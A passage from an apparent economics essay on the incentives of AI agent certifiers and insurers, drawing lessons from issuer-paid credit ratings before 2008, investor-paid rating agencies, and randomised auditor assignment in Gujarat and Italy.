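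It also has a product that insures against poor performance. GARP, an association for risk managers, describes the product as a contractual guarantee that AI vendors can offer, backed by a group of reinsurers. A performance guarantee could reveal problems sooner than liability insurance does, if it pays when the system misses a target, without a lawsuit.

The difference between an MGA and a carrier explains only part of the gap in the example. An MGA with no certification business would earn $58,000 minus a fifth of the losses, so it would break even at $290,000 in losses. The evaluator's threshold is $500,000 higher because it also earns the certification fee.

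Becoming a carrier would strengthen AIUC's incentive, but it would be expensive. Dattani said that insurance depends on cheap capital and on spreading money across many kinds of risk. A company that insured only AI agents would have to hold a lot of capital in case many of them failed at once. AIUC prefers to use the balance sheets of insurers that have paid claims for hundreds of years.

### If the profit commission stops at zero

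In the arrangements described so far, the evaluator has to pay the carrier when a policy loses money. Dattani described milder consequences for AIUC after large losses, which suggests that AIUC can lose all its insurance income but cannot end up owing the carrier money.

If the profit commission cannot fall below zero, the evaluator in the example earns $158,000 in a year without claims and $130,000 in a year with them, whether claims total $140,000, $1 million or $10 million. It has $28,000 at stake, less than a fifth of its income. Even if a bad year eliminated the base commission too, the evaluator would keep the $100,000 fee, so it never loses money by passing the developer, however dangerous the agent is.

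| Arrangement | Expected income from passing the developer | Gain ends when expected insured losses reach |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier that does its own testing, with no certification fee | $140,000 − L | $140,000 |
| MGA with no certification fee, or a fee due whatever the result | $58,000 − 0.2L | $290,000 |
| MGA that earns the fee only on a pass | $158,000 − 0.2L | $790,000 |
| The same, if half of certified developers buy insurance | $129,000 − 0.1L | $1.29 million |
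| MGA that earns the fee only on a pass, with no negative profit commission | $130,000 to $158,000 | Never |

The floor costs the carrier most when losses are rare and large. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing a $2.8 million insured loss, and otherwise causes none. The expected loss is $140,000 a year, so the carrier should break even before it pays any profit commission. Without the floor, the evaluator's profit commission would average zero. With it, the evaluator collects $28,000 in 19 years out of 20 and pays nothing back in the other, so the carrier loses an average of $26,600 a year.

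A carrier is likely to calculate the profit commission on all of an MGA's policies together. Mindgard describes it as depending on the performance of the whole book of business, which makes the incentive stronger in good years. If the evaluator has 20 insured developers with $40,000 of losses each, the carrier's profit is $2 million and the evaluator's share is $400,000. Passing one more developer, whose agent then causes a $1 million loss, would bring in $130,000 in fee and base commission but reduce the profit commission by $172,000, so the evaluator would do better to refuse.

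If an earlier claim of $3 million has already wiped out the year's profit, the profit commission is zero and cannot go lower. The same dangerous agent then brings the evaluator $130,000 at no cost, unless the contract carries the deficit into later years.

### The threat of losing the carrier

Even with a commission floor of zero, AIUC faces the threat Kvist described, because a carrier can leave after large losses whatever the commission terms.

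How well the carrier's threat to leave works depends on how much the evaluator would lose. In another invented case, an evaluator has 100 certified developers, 50 of which buy insurance and have expected losses of $60,000 each. The evaluator earns $2.3 million a year from the insurance and $10 million from certification fees. If the carrier left and took a year to replace, the evaluator would lose $2.3 million. It earns at least $130,000 by passing a dangerous agent, so the threat deters it only if passing that agent raises the chance of losing the carrier by about six percentage points or more.

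If the evaluator would instead have to close, and could otherwise have expected three more years of income, it would lose $36.9 million, so a rise of about a third of a percentage point is enough.

Kvist may be right that AIUC could not survive losing its insurers, because without an insurance business it could hardly claim to have money at stake. But airlines might still want test reports, and an evaluator that could cover its costs with certification fees has less reason to fear losing its insurer.

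A new carrier might be hard to find. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of carriers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Dattani said most major carriers had filed for such exclusions. These exclusions make Kvist's threat more serious for now, but they also leave more businesses looking for specialist cover, which may attract new carriers and weaken the threat.

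The carrier also has to notice when the evaluator becomes careless. Suppose each policy has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a year if the evaluator tests carefully and a 4% chance if it doesn't. With 25 policies, a careless evaluator has a 36% chance of a year without claims, while a careful one has a 40% chance of at least one claim. A carrier that compared the two on one year's results would often drop the wrong one.

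The carrier could look at the tests instead of waiting for claims, since it receives AIUC's data and can set its own criteria for accepting customers. That would catch an evaluator that passed agents with poor scores. It would be less effective against an evaluator that produced good scores by using weak attacks, unless the carrier hired its own testers.

A bad year is harder to interpret because AIUC is new. According to TBPN Digest, Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it collects the data it needs to price AI risks well. This is reasonable for a new kind of insurance, but a carrier that expects early losses may blame them on inexperience when lax testing was the cause. Investors' money would also help AIUC through a year without profit commission. Neely (2026) reported in *AIUC $40m* in September 2026 that the company had raised $40 million, but did not make clear whether that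 includes the $15 million from its launch.

The threat that the carrier will leave is weakest against a gradual decline in standards. If the evaluator with 50 insured developers lowers its certification standard slightly, so that the expected loss on each policy rises from $60,000 to $90,000, its profit commission falls by $300,000 a year. But if the easier test attracts three more developers, and half of such customers buy insurance, they bring in about $360,000, so the evaluator is better off. The carrier has little reason to leave, because it still makes $50,000 on each policy before it pays the profit commission, even though insured losses have risen by half.

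## How issuer-paid credit ratings became inflated

In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave AAA, their highest grade, to thousands of bonds backed by home loans and other debts. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,880 downgrades of such bonds by Moody's between January and September 2008, of which 11,327 were of bonds rated AAA. The average downgrade was 5.6 notches, or steps on the rating scale, compared with 2.2 for ordinary corporate bonds.

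The issuer, meaning the company or bank that sells a bond, usually paid for the bond's rating, and the rating agencies did not share investors' losses. There is strong evidence that the agencies loosened their standards to keep business. They also made honest mistakes, and issuers could have obtained ratings that were too high even from agencies that never loosened their standards.

### Turning mortgages into AAA bonds

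To create a mortgage-backed security, a bank pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in slices called tranches. Borrowers' payments went first to the senior tranche and then to the ones below it. If a pool holds $1 billion of loans and the senior tranche is $700 million, the lower tranches absorb the first $300 million of losses, so the senior tranche can be quite safe even if each loan is risky. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools and slices other debts in the same way, such as loans to companies or tranches of mortgage-backed securities.

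To decide how much of the deal deserved an AAA rating, the agency used software to simulate thousands of possible futures for the pool (Griffin and Tang, 2009, *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*). The main inputs were how likely each debt was to default, how much money lenders would recover, and how strongly defaults would cluster. The agency then looked for a level of losses that the pool was very unlikely to exceed. Fitch, for example, allowed a 0.08% chance of exceeding it over seven years. If that level was 30% of the pool, up to 70% of the deal could be rated AAA.

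The likelihood that loans would default together was the hardest part to estimate. Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a senior claim fails only if both default. If the loans are unrelated, the claim fails 1% of the time. If they always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than either loan. CDOs built from mortgage securities were badly exposed to errors in this estimate. In those that Benmelech and Dlugosz examined, about 70% of the assets were home-loan securities, and about three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006.

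Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they usually knew the likely result before they applied and could rearrange a deal until it passed. If an agency's analysts still objected, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and go to a competitor. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the bank could also keep the unwanted opinion secret, according to Griffin, Nickerson and Tang's *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013). The paper quotes Eric Kolchinsky, who ran a CDO team at Moody's. He told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse just one deal, and that the banker brought in another agency and still got his AAA ratings.

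Issuers worked to get AAA ratings because the ratings attracted buyers. Regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and many pension funds could buy only bonds above a certain grade. A fund that could not buy a risky loan could buy the AAA tranche of a pool of risky loans, and that tranche paid more interest than a corporate bond with the same rating. Many investors also seem to have assumed that AAA bonds carried no risk. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that AA bonds were almost as safe and that the rules for money market funds accepted them too, yet banks made far fewer of them.

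A AAA rating also made borrowing cheaper. In Griffin and Tang's sample, AAA tranches paid investors about 0.34 percentage points more than a benchmark interest rate, and AA tranches about 0.65. On $700 million, the difference is roughly $2.2 million a year, while a rating for a deal of about that size cost around $500,000. AAA tranches made up 84% of the value of all rated CDO tranches in the sample, while only 12% of corporate debt was rated AAA.

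### Error, inflation and shopping

A rating can be too high because the agency honestly believed something false about the bond. It can also be too high because of rating inflation, in which the agency gives a more favourable grade than its own evidence supports. In rating shopping, the issuer asks several agencies for an opinion and buys or publishes only the most favourable, which can push published ratings up even if every agency is honest.

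The agencies made many honest errors. Lenders had made few subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) before the boom, so the agencies had little experience of how such loans performed when house prices fell nationwide. Until December 2005, S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt treated defaults in different industries as unrelated. Investors with their own money at risk made similar mistakes. Citigroup alone had written off $34 billion on mortgage-based CDOs by October 2008.

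Error and inflation can be hard to separate. Hill's *Why Did Rating Agencies Do Such a Bad Job Rating Subprime Securities?* recounts how Moody's gave an AAA rating in 2006 to a new product made of bets on the creditworthiness of hundreds of companies. Fitch's models had put it barely above junk. Moody's later found a coding error that might have raised the rating by as much as four notches. It corrected the code, but a committee also made other changes to the method, and new versions of the product still got AAA. The committee dropped one further change because, according to an internal document, "it did not help the rating". The original rating was probably a mistake, but the later ones are much harder to excuse.

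In another of Hill's examples, from 2001, an analyst asked for data on the individual home loans behind a CDO. A managing director called the request "TOTALLY UNREASONABLE" and told him to produce an estimate anyway. An agency that rates this way has no evidence contradicting its rating because it has avoided collecting any.

### Why the best of three honest opinions is biased

Suppose 70% of a deal deserves a AAA rating. Three agencies study it independently, and each is equally likely to conclude that the right share is 60%, 70% or 80%. Each agency is right on average. The bank asks all three and publishes only the highest answer.

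All three agencies say 60% in one case out of 27. The highest answer is 70% in seven cases and 80% in the other 19. The average published share is therefore

(1 × 60% + 7 × 70% + 19 × 80%) / 27 = 76.7%

On a $1 billion deal, the AAA tranche is on average $67 million too large, although nobody has lied. The bias grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree:

| What each agency might conclude | One agency | Best of two | Best of three |
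|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, 70% or 71% | 70% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| 60%, 70% or 80% | 70% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| 50%, 70% or 90% | 70% | 78.9% | 83.3% |

Skreta and Veldkamp (2008), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, use this effect to explain why the problem arose when it did. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades. Shopping brings little benefit if the agencies nearly always agree, as in the table's first row. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the assets later became more complex, so honest opinions about them varied more and shopping became worthwhile.

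Investors who knew the bank had asked three agencies could allow for the bias. They could also demand two AAA ratings, which would limit the AAA tranche to the second-highest of the three agencies' answers. In this example, that answer averages exactly 70%.

An agency that had to pay for losses would have a reason to correct the bias. It gets the job mostly when it has been too optimistic, so it would lose money on its deals until it learned to lower its estimates. An agency that earns only a fee can ignore the bias. Loss-linked revenue could therefore help even when an evaluator is already honest, provided the losses are large enough for it to notice.

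### Why ratings get worse in a boom

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's (2012) model, a rating agency decides whether to inflate a rating by weighing the fee it can earn today against the damage to its reputation if investors find out. Competition between agencies doesn't necessarily help, because it gives issuers more agencies to choose from. The temptation to inflate is strongest in a boom, when few bonds default and more investors trust ratings without checking them.

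Suppose, using invented figures, that an agency earns $500,000 by inflating a rating but would lose $20 million of future business if the bond failed and investors blamed the agency. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected loss is $1 million, so the agency should refuse. In a boom the chance might fall to 1%, which reduces the expected loss to $200,000 and makes inflating the rating profitable. The boom may be over by the time the bond fails, but the agency will already have collected its fee.

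Profit commission has a similar weakness, because it is highest in years with few claims, when standards may be slipping.

### More AAA than the model allowed

Some of the best evidence of inflation comes from an agency's own calculations. Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three large agencies, which they do not name, on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the agency's model would have allowed 63.4% of a deal to be rated AAA, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. It exceeded the model's figure in 84% of the deals.

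Agencies say openly that they don't rely only on a model to set a rating, since an experienced manager or an insurance policy, for example, might make a CDO safer than the simulation suggests. Griffin and Tang found that such features explained almost none of the adjustments. The best predictor was the model's own result. In the fifth of deals where the model gave the smallest AAA share, the agency raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%. In the fifth where the model gave the largest, the agency added almost nothing. Very different pools of debt therefore ended up with AAA tranches of similar size, as one would expect if banks came with a target in mind.

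Good judgement could explain some of this pattern. Random errors make many of a model's lowest scores too low, so sensible analysts would raise them. But sensible adjustments should make the ratings more accurate, and the CDOs with the largest upward adjustments later suffered more downgrades, even when Griffin and Tang compared deals of the same type and year.

The agency also used a looser definition of AAA than the one it published. Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA. New deals began to meet the published standard around that date, but the agency kept judging old deals by the looser one. The looser definition added about 2.7 percentage points of AAA, less than the adjustments did. Together, the two practices left the average AAA tranche with the protection that the agency's rules required for BBB, eight notches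 lower.

The adjustments were smallest in 2003 and 2004, then grew every year to 18.2 percentage points in 2007. This fits the idea that ratings inflation grows in a boom. However, the data cannot show why the analysts made the adjustments, which may have had a legitimate but unrecorded reason.

### Did issuers shop, or did agencies give way?

Griffin and colleagues compared Moody's with S&P to find out why agencies inflated ratings. They distinguished rating shopping from catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to match a more lenient competitor. Catering inflates ratings, though it happens because issuers can shop for them.

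If banks shopped for ratings and the agencies kept to their standards, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than a CDO with one, because the second agency may have refused to rate the latter AAA. Investors seem to have reasoned this way. Across the 2,466 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had interest rates, investors demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest from deals that only one of the two agencies had rated. By a more cautious estimate of 0.04 points, a second rating was worth about $1.5 million on an average deal, three times what it cost.

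The investors were wrong, because CDOs with one rating did better than CDOs rated by both agencies. Their odds of a formal default notice were only about a quarter as high. Double ratings were also common, covering about 85% of the money in AAA tranches. When both agencies rated a tranche and one chose AAA, the other nearly always did too.

Despite this agreement, the two agencies' assumptions differed widely. Griffin and colleagues compared the assumptions each agency had used in its model for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default risk differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how defaults would cluster differed by 57%. Run through the same model, these assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10%.

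Moody's and S&P narrowed the differences between their models' results by adjusting their ratings. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically granted 7% more than its own model allowed. When S&P's model was the more generous one, Moody's also adjusted, but by about half as much. After the crisis began, S&P downgraded a CDO more severely than Moody's did if S&P had originally judged the assets to be riskier. This pattern is hard to explain if S&P had raised the original rating because of favourable information missing from its model.

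Griffin and colleagues caution that only 11% of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and that those deals may have differed in ways the data do not capture. The comparison of adjustments also gives only a rough picture of how the agencies influenced each other. Still, catering explains the agencies' close agreement on grades, their underlying disagreement and the later downgrades better than shopping alone does.

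Benmelech and Dlugosz found more support for shopping in a study of 30,499 mortgage-backed and similar securities held by 534 CDOs. After accounting for type and year, securities with one rating were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded. The unadjusted rates showed the opposite pattern. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 13% of the securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three, but securities with more ratings also tended to be of riskier types or from worse years.

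The two results conflict less than they seem to. Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs, while Griffin and colleagues studied the CDOs themselves and followed them through the worst of the downgrades, until June 2010. Ratings shopping may have mattered more for the simpler securities. Even there, it can explain only part of the damage, since just 6% of the securities had a single rating.

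According to Griffin and colleagues, He, Qian and Strahan (2012) found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities got more favourable ratings than small ones, and that the large issuers' securities later performed worse. An agency that offends a large issuer risks losing many future deals. Investors apparently suspected that the ratings were inflated, because they demanded higher interest from large issuers, though not enough to cover the losses that followed.

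### The case against blaming issuer payment

Hill thinks conflicts of interest cannot explain the inflated ratings, at least not on their own. Issuers also pay for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, and those ratings held up far better. Only 6.2% of investment-grade corporate debt had an AAA rating in 2001, down from 25% in 1979, so the agencies were not giving top grades to everyone who paid. For some mortgage deals, investors insisted on a rating from one particular agency, which then had little reason to fear competitors. Hill also argues that selling high grades would destroy an agency's business, because ratings are worth nothing once investors know they are for sale.

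She believes the agencies fooled themselves. Like much of Wall Street, they thought they had conquered risk with clever mathematics. Being paid by issuers gave them a "can do" attitude and made them eager to believe this, but their belief was mostly sincere.

Figures from Griffin and Tang's sample support her on one point. The agency's adjustments were 16 percentage points for CDOs of corporate loans and 8 for CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities. Yet by July 2009 it had downgraded 30% of the AAA ratings on the corporate-loan CDOs and 79% of those on the others. The collapse in house prices, which the models had badly underestimated, must explain much of that difference. Removing every adjustment would have made the mortgage CDOs safer but would not have saved most of them.

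The comparison with corporate bonds is less decisive. A bank can quickly restructure a CDO to get a better rating, but a manufacturer can't do the same with its business. Corporate bonds are also easier to understand, and most companies issue them only occasionally, so an agency loses little revenue when one client leaves. Issuer payment could therefore do great harm to CDO ratings even if it does limited harm to corporate bond ratings.

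Competition made ratings worse even for corporate bonds, where they had seemed sound. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened as Fitch took business from Moody's and S&P. As Griffin and colleagues and Benmelech and Dlugosz describe the results, the two older agencies' ratings became more favourable to issuers and less informative. The study found no support for ratings shopping, so the older agencies seem to have lowered their own standards. The decline was much smaller than the collapse in mortgage ratings.

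Hill's argument about suicide also depends on the decision-makers still being there when the firm suffered. One analytical manager hoped, in an email she quotes, that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The firms also survived. Hill reports with some astonishment that investors barely changed how they used ratings after the crisis. S&P kept its place in the market even after paying $1.5 billion in 2015 to settle a government lawsuit.

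Lucas (2023) raises a different objection in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*. Sales of new subprime mortgage bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P could no longer win customers in that market by giving generous ratings. It also badly needed to repair its reputation. If the hope of fees had been the only problem, its ratings should have become accurate.

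They remained much too high. In July 2008 analysts at the bank UBS named 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all 257 did. S&P still rated 39 of them as investment grade, a label for fairly safe bonds. (Lucas's benchmarks include UBS forecasts that he published himself, but in this case the outcome proved them right.)

Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts were not good at judging credit. He partly blames issuer payment, because it let the agency earn money for decades without needing to be accurate, and the agency lost the skill. If he is right, changing how evaluators are paid would not immediately improve their judgement.

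S&P may have had other reasons to delay. It still wanted business from the same banks in other markets, and each downgrade was an admission of error that might help someone suing it. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model also predicts that agencies will be slow to correct mistakes. The episode shows that ratings can stay wrong long after the most obvious incentive to inflate them has gone, but it doesn't separate incompetence from other causes as clearly as Lucas suggests.

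Hill concedes that the ratings might not have been so bad if issuers had not paid for them, and the evidence supports that view. Bad forecasts of the housing market probably caused most of the damage to mortgage CDOs. Issuer payment made the ratings worse because the agencies resolved their doubts in the client's favour and had little reason to look for further reasons for doubt.

### What AI certification has in common with this

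AI agents are new and complicated, and there is no long record of losses to judge them by, so honest evaluators may disagree about them as widely as the rating agencies did about CDOs. Platforms such as ElevenLabs matter far more to an evaluator than its other clients do. A developer can study the published standard before applying for certification, much as banks studied the agencies' software, and AIUC helps the developer fix whatever falls short of the standard.

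Shopping for an evaluator is harder for now because AIUC runs its own technical tests, so a developer would have to go to a different standard to get a second opinion. If AIUC lets other firms run the tests, as it hopes to, developers will be able to look for the most lenient firm.

Repeated testing can have the same effect as ratings shopping, even with a single evaluator. Suppose an agent that deserves to fail has a 30% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer makes only superficial repairs and tries three times, the agent has a 66% chance of passing at least once. AIUC normally tests again after repairs, which is sensible when the repairs are real. To keep the standard from weakening, the evaluator has to use new attacks each time and count earlier failures as evidence.

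AI certification lacks the regulatory demand that made AAA ratings so valuable. Lucas notes that when regulators rely on ratings, investors want inflated ones too, because a high grade lets a bank hold less capital or a fund buy bonds with higher returns. An airline gets no such benefit from a certified AI agent and loses money if the agent is bad. But if the law protected companies from lawsuits for using certified systems, buyers and developers would both gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

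AI certification also lacks most of the outside checks that eventually exposed the rating agencies' inflated ratings. Bond prices showed that investors had doubts, and rating reports contained enough detail for researchers to compare two agencies' assumptions on 716 deals. AI certificates have no market price, and developers decide who sees the full test results. Insurance premiums could give a warning similar to that from bond prices if insurers published them.

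## What happened when someone else paid or chose the evaluator

Critics of developer-paid certification usually object both to the developer paying the evaluator and to the developer picking it. A reform can address one complaint without addressing the other. For example, a city can bill restaurants for health inspections and still decide which inspector to send. An insurer could pay for an AI agent's tests but let the developer pick the tester.

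Loss-linked revenue changes how much the evaluator earns after the developer has chosen it, but not who pays or chooses the evaluator. Its usefulness therefore depends largely on whether a pay formula can keep standards honest while the developer still makes that choice.

### When S&P started charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. In between, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, often for rating the same bonds.

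*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds. Before S&P began charging bond issuers, it gave lower grades than Moody's. Afterwards, S&P's grades rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's grades too.

The rise averaged about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. It cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Jiang and colleagues found the rise only among bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. The effect was much smaller than the inflation of CDO ratings thirty years later.

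S&P's switch also affected who chose the rating agency. An agency that sells subscriptions can rate any bond its subscribers care about, whether or not the issuer likes it. An issuer that pays can go to another agency, and Jiang and colleagues think this gave issuers more bargaining power. Their study therefore measures the combined effect of changing who pays and who chooses.

The higher grades may also have been more accurate, which would mean S&P had previously been too harsh. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that investors still paid. The pattern in the fees fits both explanations, since an agency may work harder on a bond when the issuer pays a higher fee.

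An AI evaluator could similarly gain accuracy when the developer hires it, because the developer lets it read the code and internal policies. A tester working for an airline might see only the finished product.

### Agencies that investors pay

A few smaller rating agencies are still paid by investors. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared one of them, Rapid Ratings, with Moody's. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to reflect a growing risk of default, even after accounting for Moody's dislike of frequent changes. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

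But comparing two firms cannot separate the effect of payment from differences in skill or method. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Neither payment model produced consistently better ratings, though Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden downgrades of several notches.

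Other studies test the effect of money more directly. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites work by Strobl and Xia on companies rated by both an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The paper also cites Griffin and Tang's finding that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing CDO ratings made more accurate judgements than the team that brought in business. Issuers' fees supported both teams, so an employee's distance from the client seems to matter too.

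An investor-paid agency may also improve its rivals' work. Xia (2014), in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, found that after Egan-Jones began covering a company, S&P's ratings of that company became more responsive to credit risk and its rating changes gave investors more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so other changes at those companies could explain some of the improvement.

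Competition from Fitch had the opposite effect on S&P and Moody's. Fitch gave issuers another agency to buy ratings from, whereas Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that issuers hadn't paid for. This suggests that another developer-paid AI certifier might lower standards, while a testing service for buyers might raise them, even if it covered only some agents. Buyers would need to see both the testing service's verdict and the certifier's for the service to have this effect.

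Investors who pay for ratings also have conflicts of interest, because those who own a bond benefit from a high rating and those who have bet against it benefit from a low one. In 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sanctioned the rating agency Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application for official registration. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), Egan-Jones had said it did not know its subscribers' positions, but the SEC found that its staff knew some of them. An AI evaluator working for an airline could face similar pressure if the airline had already installed the agent and wanted to justify the decision.

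Investor-paid ratings may not take over the market even if they are more accurate. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a mathematical model of competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, some investors rely on others to pay for ratings, and issuer-paid agencies adapt to the competition. The investor-paid agency ends up repeating work its rival has already done, which makes society worse off overall.

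### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on honest evaluation comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly emissions audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to take samples.

An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the samples. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

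Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half the factories for the reforms and left the others under the old rules. For the selected factories, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work. Factories under the old rules paid about $480 on average.
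- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also backchecked factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

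Across all the pollutants, the results were roughly as follows:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reforms eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the whole improvement, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules.

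### Cleaner factories, but mostly the dirtiest ones

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research centre behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

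The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest audit, while factories slightly over the limit had little to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

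Honest AI evaluation would have the same limitation. A developer will fix a fault that would lose it a sale or raise its premium. But if neither buyers nor insurers care that an AI wrongly refuses refunds, the developer may not fix the fault even if the evaluator reports it accurately.

### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The sample was too small to test each change on its own, so the researchers introduced them as a package. They also expected each change's effect to depend on the others. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing better work unless someone checked it. Checks would have less effect if factories could still reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for sampling.

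Accuracy pay began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its separate effect. At the factories under the new rules, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when accuracy pay began. There was no such jump in reported pollution at the other factories.

The jump suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers used first-year results to explain how accuracy would be scored, so auditors also learned how accurate they had been. More audit firms joined the new system that year. The comparison uses the pollution that auditors reported, because the researchers lacked backchecks from the other factories for most of the period.

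Backchecks may also work when the factory still chooses and pays the auditor. After a surprise backcheck at one of its clients under the old rules, an audit firm reported more accurately at other factories under those rules. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. In choosing which factories to check, they had also favoured audit firms that worked under both systems, and those firms may have worried about losing their better-paid work under the new rules.

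### Changing only who chooses

A reform in Italy came closer to isolating the effect of who chooses the evaluator. Italian towns must have professional auditors review their budgets. Until 2012, mayors in effect chose the auditors, who served three-year terms and could be reappointed. Under a law passed in 2011, a computer picks the auditors at random. The rules on auditors' pay, which left mayors little discretion, stayed the same.

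Towns switched to randomly chosen auditors as their existing auditors' terms expired, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that had switched with towns still waiting. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with randomly chosen auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mostly by collecting more property tax. The effect was stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, which suggests that the hope of reappointment had made auditors lenient.

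Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest* and found that reported surpluses fell. They believe the new auditors stopped towns from making their accounts look better than they were. In central and southern Italy, the figures also moved closer to Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of naturally occurring numbers that invented figures often don't follow.

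The two studies define a surplus differently. Vannutelli leaves out transfers from other levels of government and interest on debt, while Barone and colleagues count all revenue and spending. They also use different comparison groups. These differences may explain the opposite results, but without backchecks neither study can show directly how truthful the accounts were. Still, both suggest that auditors behaved differently once mayors could no longer choose them.

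Random assignment can work less well if the auditor doesn't understand the work. Vannutelli found larger improvements where the auditor had more expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's affairs take time to learn. Longer assignments would probably suit evaluations of complicated AI agents.

Factories in Gujarat still pay for their audits, but since 2015 software has assigned the auditors at random. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the research, the fee is set in advance and academic experts recheck the work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since adopted random assignment in national rules for environmental audits, leaving the fees to later guidelines. A proposed US board for assigning credit rating agencies was based on the same idea.

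AIUC could likewise assign its accredited auditors at random while developers continued to pay. Random assignment would be harder for the technical tests, because AIUC runs them all itself. The organizations being audited may also resist losing the choice of auditor. In 2019, Italy's larger towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

### Paying for accuracy when the developer still chooses

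Suppose an AI evaluator makes $40,000 of profit a year from a developer and could keep the work for another three years. If an honest, strict report would make the developer 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the evaluator expects to lose 0.4 × 3 × $40,000, or $48,000, by issuing it.

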